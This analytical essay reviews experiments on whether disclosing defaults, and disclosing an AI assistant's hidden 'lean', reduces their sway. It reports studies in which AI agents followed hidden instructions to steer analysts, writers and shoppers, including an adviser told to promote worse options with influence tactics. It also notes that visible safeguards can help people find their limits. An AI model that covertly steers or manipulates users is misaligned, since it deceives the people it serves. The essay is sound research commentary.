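A follow-up with 817 people varied the landlord's motive. All the upgrades saved energy, and he told some people beforehand that he wanted to help the environment and the rest that he wanted a tax break. People chose an average of 8.91 upgrades when the motive was environmental and 7.85 when it was the tax break. Telling people how the default worked before they chose, rather than after, made no detectable difference. Since everyone knew his motive when they chose, the experiment did not compare disclosing the motive with hiding it.

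Because defaults kept working after disclosure, Steffel and colleagues concluded that disclosure doesn't protect consumers. They also asked some participants to read the notice and then write down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item. The default added 2.38 upgrades in that group, compared with 4.39 among people who only read the notice. Making people wait at least 60 seconds before choosing had no such benefit, so the task seems to work by making them consider both options, not just by slowing them down.

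### Notices that differ in what they say

"Disclosure" can mean telling people that something may influence them, telling them what it is for, or both. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues tested these separately. The figures below come from the 2017 working paper, which reports on 214 students in Rotterdam. The 2018 journal version has the same conclusions and seems to draw on a larger sample.

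Each student received €10 and could give any part of it to a climate fund, which used the money to buy and cancel real European emission permits. In four of the five groups, the screen had one button for giving €8 and another for choosing a different amount.

| Default | Notice | Average gift | Increase over no default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | €1.67 | |
| €8 | None | €3.24 | €1.57 |
| €8 | The default "might have an influence on your decision" | €2.49 | €0.82 |
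| €8 | The default is "meant to encourage higher contributions" | €2.92 | €1.25 |
| €8 | Both statements | €2.85 | €1.18 |

The four groups with a default did not differ significantly from one another, and the researchers concluded that defaults can be transparent and still effective. They were more cautious about the notice that mentioned only influence, because gifts in that group were not clearly higher than in the group with no default.

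On average, though, the default raised gifts only about half as much with the notice about influence as it did with no notice, and a fifth to a quarter less with the other two. Those differences could easily be chance, since each group had only about 43 people and their gifts varied widely. But for the same reason, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about €1.80, which is more than the default's whole effect. Even if a notice had eliminated that effect, there would have been roughly a one-in-three chance of finding no significant difference.

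*The effect of transparency on the temporal spillover effect of default nudges* (van Rookhuijzen, de Vet and Adriaanse, 2023) reports two much larger studies in which a notice *increased* take-up. Each study recruited people online for two short surveys on consecutive days, and 1,270 people completed both surveys in the first study and 1,258 in the second. On the first day, participants could take a 7-minute survey or a 12-minute one for the same pay. One group had to choose for themselves, a second found the longer survey preselected, and a third found it preselected with a notice. The notice pointed out the default, said it was meant to encourage people to choose the longer survey, and added that people "are usually unaware of its influence".

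In the first study, 40.7% of people chose the longer survey with no default, 44.7% with a silent default and 56.9% with a disclosed one. In the second, the figures were 36.8%, 49.1% and 55.0%. The next day, when no one was given a default or notice, people who had seen the notice were still more likely to take the longer survey than those who had been given the silent default (46.5% versus 38.4% in the first study, and 47.8% versus 40.5% in the second).

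In the first study, the silent default had no clear effect, so the study doesn't show a default surviving disclosure. The notice itself seems to have persuaded people. Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues suspect that participants felt some pressure to comply, because the notice repeated that the researchers hoped they would take the longer survey. People who have signed up to help with research may respond generously to such a hint, but shoppers have much less reason to do so when they learn what a retailer hopes they will buy.

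### Volunteered and compulsory notices

A company may disclose because it wants to or because the law requires it, and Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, tested whether people care which. In two online experiments, participants chose how long a study they wanted to take from five ranges of length, with 11 to 13 minutes preselected. Two groups read an identical explanation of the preselection, except that one version said the law required it and the other said the explanation was voluntary. (The abstract gives 364 participants, while the table of choices adds up to 367.)

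In the first experiment, 60.7% of participants kept the default when it was unexplained, 56.7% when a compulsory notice explained it and 94.3% when the notice was voluntary. The voluntary notice also appeared in large type inside a brightly coloured frame, so its higher figure may not be due to frankness alone. Afterwards, 89% of the people who saw it could identify the default's purpose, against 42% of those who saw the compulsory notice, many of whom had evidently not absorbed the explanation.

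The second experiment made the two notices equally prominent, and people understood them about equally well. This time 44.4% kept the unexplained default, 52.5% kept it after the compulsory notice and 71.4% after the voluntary one. The gap of 19 points between the two notices is probably real, but with fewer than 60 people in each group its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points to about 36. (A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies.)

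An AI company therefore shouldn't count on the larger figure if it discloses only after a regulator orders it to, or if it volunteers a notice about a default it set for profit. Paunov and colleagues chose a purpose they thought participants would consider beneficial, and they acknowledge that people are unlikely to see the purpose of commercial or political defaults that way.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no loss"

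A finding that disclosure made "no significant difference" means the gap between the groups was small enough to arise by chance. Disclosure may have no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one.

Suppose half of an assistant's users keep a preselected option when nobody mentions it, and the company wants to know whether a notice would reduce that share. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

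*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *d* is the fall the company wants to detect and *p* is the average of the two shares. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power).

For a fall from 50% to 40%, *d* is 0.10 and *p* is 0.45. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.2475 / 0.01, or about 390 people in each group. For a fall from 50% to 47%, *d* is 0.03 and *p* is 0.485, which gives about 4,350 people in each group. The required number is roughly proportional to 1/*d*², so detecting a fall of 3 percentage points instead of 10 takes about eleven times as many people.

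If the company runs the smaller test and the true loss is three percentage points, it has only about a 13% chance of getting a significant result. It will most likely announce that disclosure did not weaken the default, even though the notice would change 30,000 choices across a million users. Whether that change is bad depends on whether the default served the users.

A confidence interval is more informative than a significance test alone. If 50% of 390 people keep a silent default and 49% of another 390 keep a disclosed one, the interval runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 6. That rules out a collapse, but not a loss of 5 points. The second Wageningen and Leiden study found no significant difference between the silent and the disclosed default on the first day, but its interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 13, so a substantial loss is very unlikely for that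 notice and that request. The climate experiment also found no significant difference, but it rules out much less.

To find out whether a notice weakens the default *effect*, a company also needs two groups without the default, one with the notice and one without. Each of the four groups must be about twice as large as in the simple comparison, because the result includes random error from four shares instead of two. Few experiments on defaults are close to the size needed to detect a small drop in the effect.

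Researchers sometimes overlook this. Steffel and colleagues cite the experiment on medical forms as evidence that pointing out a default doesn't make it less effective, though the effect there was 10 points with the warning and 17 without.

### The pooled evidence, in 2023 and in 2025

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which helps when each one is too small to settle the question. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. The meta-analysis includes all the experiments described so far except the one on medical forms. They measured the effects with Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples.

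Transparent nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones (*g* = 0.12, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). If half of people follow a covert nudge, a *g* of 0.12 means that about 55% would follow a transparent one. By the usual convention even 0.2 counts as small, though the article calls this effect medium-sized. The researchers found no clear effect of transparency on other outcomes, such as what people thought of the nudge or whether they felt it threatened their freedom.

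Two years earlier the same team had reported no difference. *‘Fear of the Light’?*, a working paper by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, pooled 114 effects from 19 publications and found a *g* of 0.07, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.18. It averaged all the outcomes, so people's choices counted alongside their feelings about the nudge. In 2025 the team analysed the 55 effects on behaviour separately. They also separated outcomes where a higher score is good, such as finding a nudge informative, from those where it is bad, such as feeling threatened, because the two can cancel out in an average.

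The second search also ended later, in July 2024 instead of September 2022, so it could include the two studies from Wageningen and Leiden, in which the notice increased take-up. But the total number of participants fell from 20,988 to 15,855, so the team must also have changed how it counted people or which comparisons it used.

The headline finding changed from no difference to a positive effect, but the evidence changed less than that suggests. The two intervals overlap almost entirely, although the older one just includes zero and the newer one just excludes it.

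There are also good reasons to doubt that the small positive effect is real. Smaller studies tended to report larger benefits, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Two standard corrections, which estimate what a very precise study would find, gave slightly negative effects (−0.09 and −0.04), with intervals that include zero. A third, which models the chance that a result gets published, raised the effect to 0.40. Because the corrections moved the effect in opposite directions, we can't be very confident in the average. When Bruns, Fillon and colleagues used only studies that included a group with no nudge, the advantage of transparency disappeared. The effect averaged 0.04 in studies with plans registered in advance and 0.16 in the others, though that difference could also be due to chance.

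The researchers tested whether transparency helps more under some conditions than others. The effect on behaviour was clearly above zero in online studies (0.13), for nudges that change how options are arranged, such as defaults (0.16), and for topics grouped as "other" (0.23). It was close to zero for the environment, health and requests to help others. But tests found no significant differences between these categories, so the results don't show that disclosure works better online than in a laboratory. The "other" category also includes several studies whose notices included an open request to help the researchers, which the team thinks may have inflated the result.

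For anyone designing an AI product, the gaps in this literature matter more than its average effect. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects. Only two effects come from field studies. Both concerned food, and together they showed almost no difference (0.02, interval −0.08 to 0.12). A few research teams produced much of the work, and the stakes were mostly small or hypothetical. The analysis also included only studies in which a message accompanied the nudge, so it doesn't show what happens when a company mentions a default in a policy document that hardly anyone reads.

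The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a low-stakes default loses most of its effect once people know about it, but they don't rule out a modest loss or gain. They also provide little evidence about defaults that serve the company at the user's expense. Michaelsen and Sunstein therefore went too far when they wrote, in a 2023 review quoted by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, that Bovens's conjecture "has been falsified" for defaults and behaviour.

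### Why a notice might help, hurt or do nothing

Defaults work for several reasons, and a notice affects each differently. One is inertia, because keeping the preselected option saves effort. If inertia were the only reason, a notice would change little as long as switching took the same effort, though it might prompt some people to stop and think. But inertia can't explain why the earlier default still influenced answers on the second medical form, where nothing was ticked and everyone had to answer afresh. Steffel and colleagues argue that people also compare everything with the preselected option and think first of reasons to keep it. If so, knowing about the default won't help people much, but weighing both options will, as their note-taking task suggests.

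People may also take a default as an implied recommendation, assuming that whoever set it knew best. If so, a notice should strengthen the default when it reveals that experts chose the option for the user's benefit, and weaken it when it reveals that the option was chosen at random or for profit. The smaller effect on the medical forms fits this prediction. The landlord's upgrades fit it only in part. People bought fewer premium upgrades after reading the notice, but preselecting the upgrades still raised purchases by as much as it did without the notice, so the default did not work only as an implied recommendation.

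A notice can also give people a new reason to comply, such as "this helps the climate". If so, the reason should increase take-up even where nothing is preselected, and a notice about purpose should increase it more than one about influence. *Combining Defaults and Transparency Information to Increase Policy Compliance*, on an earlier online experiment by Paunov's group, supports the first prediction. Setting a default and giving the reason each increased compliance independently, and combining them increased it most. The average gifts to the climate fund fit the second prediction, but the differences were too small to count as evidence.

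In the other results, when a disclosed default works as well as a silent one, the notice may have weakened the default while the reason it gave offset the loss. A company whose honest reason is "we earn more on it" can't expect that reason to offset the loss.

Another possibility is that people trust a source that is open with them. If so, a voluntary notice should work better than a compulsory one with the same content. Paunov and colleagues found this, but one experiment with equally prominent notices is weak evidence for a general rule.

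Reactance works in the opposite direction. People who feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose may reject the preselected option to assert themselves. If so, disclosure should reduce take-up, especially among people prone to reactance and when the notice emphasizes the default's influence. In the climate experiment, Bruns and colleagues measured how threatened or angry students felt and how prone they were to reactance in general. Neither measure explained how students responded to the notices, though the groups were again small.

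Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, examined reactance and decision time together and likewise found that disclosing a default did not reduce its average effect. In the working-paper version, *Nudging* (2023), which had 623 participants, only slow deciders became more likely to keep the default when told about it. But among slow deciders, those more prone to reactance were more likely to abandon it. Disclosure can therefore have an average effect near zero even if it persuades some people and annoys others. The study did not randomly assign people to decide slowly, so those who took longer may simply have been the ones who read the notice or cared more about the choice.

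Most plausibly, several of these processes operate at once, and how much each contributes depends on the notice. That would explain why results vary so much between studies. It also means that a company can't apply a number from an experiment on climate donations to its shopping assistant.

### Which AI steering works like a default

In these experiments, people could see or easily learn what the alternatives were, knew how to get them, and could switch with almost no effort. They also chose the outcome themselves. AI steering resembles a default to the extent that it shares these features.

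| Steering | Does it resemble a default? |
|---|---|
| Google's prompt rewriter, which developers can turn off in a setting | Yes, for developers. Their users have no such setting. |
| A model preselected in a chat app's menu | Yes, provided the app keeps to the model the user sees selected. |
| An assistant that puts the house brand in the basket and shows the rivals beside it | Yes. The landlord's premium upgrades are the closest match. |
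| Details added to a vague image request | Only if the app shows the rewritten prompt and lets the user change it. |
| Removal of a politician's name from an image request | No. The user can't keep the name. |
| Silent fallback to another model | No. The user has nothing to accept or decline. |
| A steering vector that makes answers more cheerful | No. The user never sees the unsteered answer. |
| An assistant that praises the house brand in its answer | No. This is advice, and it changes what the user knows about the options. |

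Companies can turn some other kinds of hidden steering into defaults. When ChatGPT moves an emotional message to another model, the app could preselect that model, explain why, and let the user switch back with one click. The experiments suggest but don't prove that many people would keep the preselected model, particularly if the explanation gave a purpose they shared. Experiments on surveys or hot chocolate can't estimate how many people would switch back in a crisis, and OpenAI would have to decide whether even a few doing so was acceptable.

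The question of whether the "default effect" survives disclosure hardly applies to silent fallback as it now works. A notice doesn't return the request to the stronger model, so the fallback still happens whatever the user thinks of it. The notice may change how much users trust the answer and how they word their next request.

Advice also differs from a default in that it gives people beliefs about the product. A shopper who finds a kettle already in her basket can compare it with the others on the page and remove it with a click. If an assistant also tells her that this house-brand kettle is the quietest and most reliable, she can still remove it, but learning that the assistant is steered toward the house brand won't help her work out which parts of its description to stop believing.

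## Does an AI's lean still sway people who know of it?

A lean is the option someone has set an AI to favour when several are defensible, such as a shop's house-brand kettle. Experiments on defaults can't show how much a lean still sways people once it is disclosed, because an assistant with a lean also argues for its choice. Anthropic published the most careful measurement of a lean's influence in October 2026. Nobody in that trial knew of the lean, but the trial's design shows what a test of disclosure would need.

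### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, people who work out from data what caused what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs its own code. They had to estimate an advisory programme's effect on the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend rolling it out or discontinuing it. The analysis required four decisions, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend. Turner (2026) reproduces the full list of decisions in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

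| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in the farms' levels | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms to cover | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By each farm's production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

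For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which side the agent would favour, and a hidden system prompt instructed it accordingly. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers report this as an effect of 72 percentage points, because about 86% of people would choose yield per hectare if the agent leaned toward it and about 14% would if the agent leaned the other way.

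When the agent argued against the side a participant had already taken, the participant switched in 60% of cases. The researchers estimated that the agent's lean increased switching by 53 points.

The lean had a weaker and less certain effect on the final recommendation. It shifted the share choosing each option by 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069), and if the lean had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time. The lean also seemed to make people more likely, by 23 points, to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate of the programme's benefits, but this could also be chance (*p* = 0.110). The trial could easily have missed a substantial effect on the recommendation, because each participant made only one, and a simple comparison of two groups of 25 people can reliably detect only a difference of about 40 points.

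The lean may also have influenced the recommendations indirectly. Someone who knew only the four coin flips on the analytical decisions could have predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, against 61% for always guessing the more common one. That is a difference of about ten people, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, so the result needs confirming in another sample. If it holds, a notice beside the final recommendation comes too late, after the choices that largely determine it.

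Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent's position had been assigned, and that people who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A company that surveys its users about steering would get a similarly incomplete picture.

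### The advice was visible and its source was hidden

The participants knew they were working with an AI agent. They read everything it told them, could see which option it preferred, and could check its reasons against the data. Only the source of its preference was hidden from them, so the trial is quite unlike silent prompt rewriting.

The agent gives a careful analyst two kinds of evidence, its arguments and its recommendation. Suppose she has no view on whether to weight farms equally, and believes that the agent's recommendations suit the data 80% of the time. The recommendation alone should then raise her confidence in that option from 50% to 80%. Once she learns that a coin flip chose the agent's side, the recommendation is no longer evidence, and she should go back to 50%. The arguments are as sound as before, but she now knows that the agent would have argued the opposite case had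 the coin landed differently, so she has a reason to ask for that case.

Disclosure could therefore leave much of the influence in place even if everyone responds rationally. How much it removes depends on whether participants followed the agent because they trusted it or because of its arguments. Participants repeated those arguments, which suggests that the content mattered, but people may also repeat an argument to justify a choice they made for other reasons. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along.

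The agent's arguments had little competition in the conversations. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose otherwise. The researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of later judgments to stay close to the first figure or proposal. If anchoring is at work, a company has less reason to expect a notice to have much effect, since someone who distrusts the first proposal still has to think of an alternative.

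The analysts arguably did nothing wrong, since both options were defensible, the agent was honest, and an hour is a short time to settle every question of method from scratch. Delegating a choice is often sensible when you have no strong view on it. But it becomes a problem when someone else relies on the analyst's signature as evidence of independent judgment. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an agent. A cooperative that hired three analysts for three opinions might get the same opinion from each if they all used the same agent.

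An AI could lean towards certain options without any hidden instruction. In a check reported by KIberblick, an agent with no assigned lean picked the same combination of five options in 91% of its runs. Five choices between two options allow 32 combinations, so an agent choosing at random would pick any given one about 3% of the time. Honest disclosure for the ordinary product would thus mean telling users that the agent usually favours these five options and that nobody chose them on purpose.

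The 86% figure probably shouldn't be applied unchanged to that product. The researchers explicitly instructed the agent to argue for a side, and an uninstructed agent may push less. The trial used one task with synthetic data. Participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had two years' experience or less, so a veteran agricultural economist might have resisted more. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the best result. The late registration matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but the borderline result for the recommendation deserves more caution.

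### Other hidden leans

Two earlier lines of research make it likely that the trial's main finding extends beyond data analysis. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions people expressed in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The survey result is more worrying, because a writer might accept a slanted sentence to save effort without believing it, but she has no such reason to change her survey answers.

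Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had Democrats and Republicans discuss American political topics with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. In one of the two experiments, participants formed opinions for or against policies they knew little about. People tended to move toward the chatbot's side, even when it was the opposite of their own party's. The participants did not know that the chatbot was biased, so the study didn't test disclosure. The closest evidence it offers is a weak association between knowing more about AI and being less influenced. But people who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in education or in how firmly they hold their opinions, so the association doesn't show that telling people about bias would protect them.

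In these experiments and in Anthropic's trial, people chose between positions that a reasonable person could hold. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), about an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave an AI adviser a worse aim. They had 233 people rate four options for everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend, before and after talking to an adviser. One option was the best for the scenario. The three worse ones included a product that locks the buyer into a subscription and, in the emotional scenarios, blaming oneself.

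One adviser was neutral, one had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and a third had that instruction plus a set of established influence tactics. The two steered advisers raised the odds that people preferred the worse option roughly five to eight times. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Yet 86.8% and 78.9% of those who used the steered advisers for financial decisions called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. A company that monitors only satisfaction would see a fairly small dip and could miss the harm.

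### When people know that an AI wrote it

The least a company can disclose is that an AI wrote a text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying an expert AI model wrote the message, others saw one saying a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far views moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

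The high rate of belief rules out the simplest explanation for the result, that people overlooked the label or didn't trust it. But a label that calls the AI an expert may reassure readers as much as it warns them. Finding "no significant effect" also doesn't exclude a modest loss of influence, and the same is true of the smaller experiments on defaults.

Other experiments have found that labelling a message as an AI's can make people think less of it or its source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as an AI's than when the same arguments were labelled as a human's, particularly a human expert's. In another, people preferred vaccine messages labelled as coming from a health authority to those labelled as an AI's. In a third, people who learned that an AI had written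 the advice rated the source as less competent, but their view of the advice and their intention to use it didn't change. When a message was tailored to the reader's personality, disclosing that an AI wrote it made little difference.

These results are easier to reconcile if one separates readers' opinions of a message from their opinions on its subject after reading it. Readers may rate a text lower because an AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it. The survey's examples mostly concern ratings and preferences, while Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views of the policy changed. That change is the relevant measure of whether steering still works.

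A label that identifies a chatbot as AI does not disclose its lean. The analysts in Anthropic's trial all knew that their advice came from an AI, and they followed it anyway. A law requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI would not have told them anything new.

### When people know of a bias

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues again studied the opinionated writing assistant. In two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, people wrote about social issues while the assistant offered autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. A survey afterwards found that their attitudes had moved toward that side. Most were unaware of the bias or of its influence on them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift.

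This is the best evidence so far that an AI's lean can still sway people who have been told of it. It is more troubling than the result for authorship labels, because the warning was about the very thing influencing people. One possible reason is that people find it hard to apply a general warning to a particular sentence. A writer who has read that her assistant is biased must still decide whether each suggestion is slanted or simply true. The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions did when shown as fixed text. Perhaps people defend a view more readily once they have written it themselves, in which case a warning given afterwards has to overcome their commitment to the view as well as correct it.

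This result doesn't necessarily apply to every disclosure. A warning that an assistant is biased gives readers a reason to be suspicious, but doesn't explain why the owner set the bias. A writer who is told "a chain of coal companies pays us to have this assistant defend coal" knows which suggestions to distrust and why, so she may well react differently from one who is told only "this assistant can be biased".

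People can also be told what the AI has done to their own text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI assistance. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which had involved AI and guessed what the writers were like. With AI, writers came across as more opinionated, more competent, more positive and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when the researchers had made them aware of the distortions.

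A company might take this as consent, with some justification, because the writers knew what the assistance did and chose it. But they still objected to the side effect, and accepted it for the sake of better prose. The researchers then trained reward models, programs that score texts so that a language model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones, to avoid these distortions. This worked, but writers accepted the resulting texts less often. Neither disclosure nor the technical fix resolved the conflict between what people wanted from the text and what they disliked about it.

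The consequences also reached readers, who had no part in the choice and would not see a notice shown only to the writer. In a further test with 8,798 readers, more distorted AI writing was more persuasive, and readers trusted AI-assisted writers more.

### When people know which way it leans

Only a few experiments come close to telling people which way an AI leans. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on a writing assistant when the researchers presented it as having values. This points the opposite way from the result on warnings, but it measures reliance, and people can take fewer suggestions from an assistant and still be swayed by the ones they take. The statement of values may have had an effect because, unlike a general caution about AI, it describes the particular assistant a person is using.

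Advertising is the clearest commercial case. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people used a chatbot that, for some of them, put targeted ads in its answers, with or without a disclosure like those on websites and mobile apps. Such a disclosure reveals a commercial interest in part of the answer, so it comes closer to naming a lean than any label saying that an AI wrote it.

Even with the disclosure, 49.15% of participants did not notice any advertisements. People rated answers containing advertisements as more credible and more helpful than ordinary answers when there was no disclosure, but found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when there was one. The experiment measured what people thought of the chatbot, not whether they would still have bought the advertised product.

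An experiment can underestimate how much disclosure weakens steering if many people miss the notice. Suppose a lean raises sales of the house brand by 20 points, and understanding the notice would halve that effect. If half of shoppers miss the notice, the average effect falls to 15 points, and a small experiment will probably find no significant difference. The company could then report that its steering works despite disclosure, even though the effect stayed that large only because so many shoppers missed the notice. An experiment therefore has to record who understood the notice, but still compare the groups as they were assigned, because people who read notices carefully may be harder to influence to begin with.

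Several participants in the advertising experiment asked the chatbot about the advertisements, the targeting and how it made money. They evidently expected to be able to question it about its interests, as they might a salesman. Users can't get such answers from a fixed label, or from a chatbot instructed to keep quiet about its sponsors.

### Where the evidence runs out

Sorted by what people knew, the experiments leave the most important question almost untouched.

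| What people knew about the AI's influence | Experiment | Did it still move them? |
|---|---|---|
| They were using an AI, and nothing about its lean | Herdağdelen and colleagues; Jakesch and colleagues; Fisher and colleagues | Yes |
| An AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | Yes, with no detectable loss |
| The assistant is biased | Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Yes, with no detectable loss |
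| What AI assistance does to their text | Röttger and colleagues | They still preferred the AI's text |
| The answer contains advertising | *Ads that Talk Back* | Not measured; half missed the advertising |
| The assistant has certain values | *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* | They relied on it less |
| Which option this AI favours, who set that lean and why | None of these | Unknown |

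The rows near the top suggest that vague disclosures do little to weaken an AI's influence, but they don't show that the same is true of the disclosures in the lower rows. The tenants in Steffel and colleagues' experiment held back once a notice revealed the landlord's interest, so people do seem to use information about motive when they get it. It is less clear whether they could use it to resist an articulate adviser.

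A company that publishes only "our AI may reflect certain preferences" can thus expect to keep most of its influence. This should not reassure the company, because the publicity test requires a statement that people can recognise and object to, and most of the statements tested in the experiments would fail it.

### The experiment that nobody has run

Adding a few more groups to Anthropic's design would be enough to answer the question. The agent's hidden instructions, the coin flips and the five decisions would stay the same, and only the message participants read beside each of the agent's suggestions would change.

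| Group | Message beside the suggestion |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | "AI agents sometimes favour one method for reasons unrelated to your data." |
| 3 | "This agent has instructions to favour crop yield per hectare." |
| 4 | The same, and "A coin flip chose that option." |
| 5 | The same as group 3, and "A statistician chose it because she thinks it suits farm data." |
| 6 | The same as group 3, and "Someone who earns a bonus if you choose it selected that option." |

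The last two messages have to be true. But if a statistician really picks the lean, she will pick the option she thinks is better, and the researchers will lose the random assignment that makes the trial convincing. They could instead find two statisticians who disagree and toss a coin to decide whose preference the agent follows. For group 6, they could promise one person a bonus for each choice of the first option and another person a bonus for each choice of the second, then toss a coin to decide which person's option the agent favours. Every message would then be honest, though incomplete, and the lean would still be random.

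The main comparison is how often each group follows the lean. A group that followed it 50% of the time would no longer be under its influence. A rate below 50% would mean people were rejecting an option *because* the agent favoured it, which is a sign of reactance and no more independent than obedience. If group 4 dropped well below group 5, people would be distinguishing an uninformative lean from an expert one, much as the careful analyst would. If groups 3 to 6 all stayed near 86%, the arguments would account for nearly all of the influence, and telling people where a lean came from would do little to protect them.

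The number of analysts needed depends on how much disclosure weakens the lean's effect. Suppose a message cut the share of decisions that follow the lean from 86% to 81%, which would lower the effect from 72 points to 62. The formula for comparing two shares gives about 860 decisions per group, or 216 analysts making four decisions each. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so each adds less information than a decision by somebody new. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number rises to about 350 analysts per group, which is a lot of professionals to hire, even for an hour. If a message halved the effect to 36 points, about 35 analysts per group would be enough with the same correlation, so six groups of the original size could establish whether disclosure makes a large difference.

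A seventh group, which might be more useful to designers than any of the others, would get no message about the lean, but its agent would have to give the best case for both options. KIberblick reports that the researchers suggest that agents do this, and that they ask for the expert's own view first. If this group followed the lean much less often than groups 3 to 6, companies should focus on showing alternatives instead of explaining motives. That result would match Steffel and colleagues' finding that people resisted a default better after writing down reasons for both choices.

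Some early evidence suggests that people defer less to an AI agent's result when they also see alternative analyses. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article in a design magazine, describes a University of Washington experiment in which 48 novice analysts reviewed the output of a data-analysis agent. When the screen showed alternative analyses, their deference to an extreme result fell by 0.63 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Reviewing took about 138 seconds longer and required more mental effort, and showing nine alternatives had no clear advantage over showing three. However, experts had prepared the alternatives, and an agent with a lean might choose weak ones.

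The same article describes a Google DeepMind prototype that flags choices the user's request had left open. Its 16 users' median rating for considering alternatives they wouldn't have thought of rose from 4 to 6, but their median rating for mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. One user first reacted to the more prominent prompts with "don't tell me what to do."

A company with a shopping assistant could run a simpler version of Anthropic's experiment on its own product without hiring any professionals. When two kettles suit a shopper about equally, the company could randomly choose which one the assistant favours and vary what the shopper is told about that choice. It would need to get her consent to take part in research without revealing what other shoppers are told. With enough shoppers, the company could detect losses of a few points that Anthropic's design would miss, and it would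 measure actual purchases instead of recommendations to a fictional cooperative.

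## When a visible safeguard is easier to avoid

A shopper who learns that an assistant favours the house brand can harmlessly buy another kettle. A safeguard against misuse also has to work on people trying to get past it, and a notice can help them find its limits. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for hiding one of the safeguards in Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Within two days of protest, it apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible.

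### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Anthropic gave Fable 5 extra classifiers to make it safe enough for everyone. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the launch announcement's description of how most of these classifiers worked. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and Anthropic told the user.

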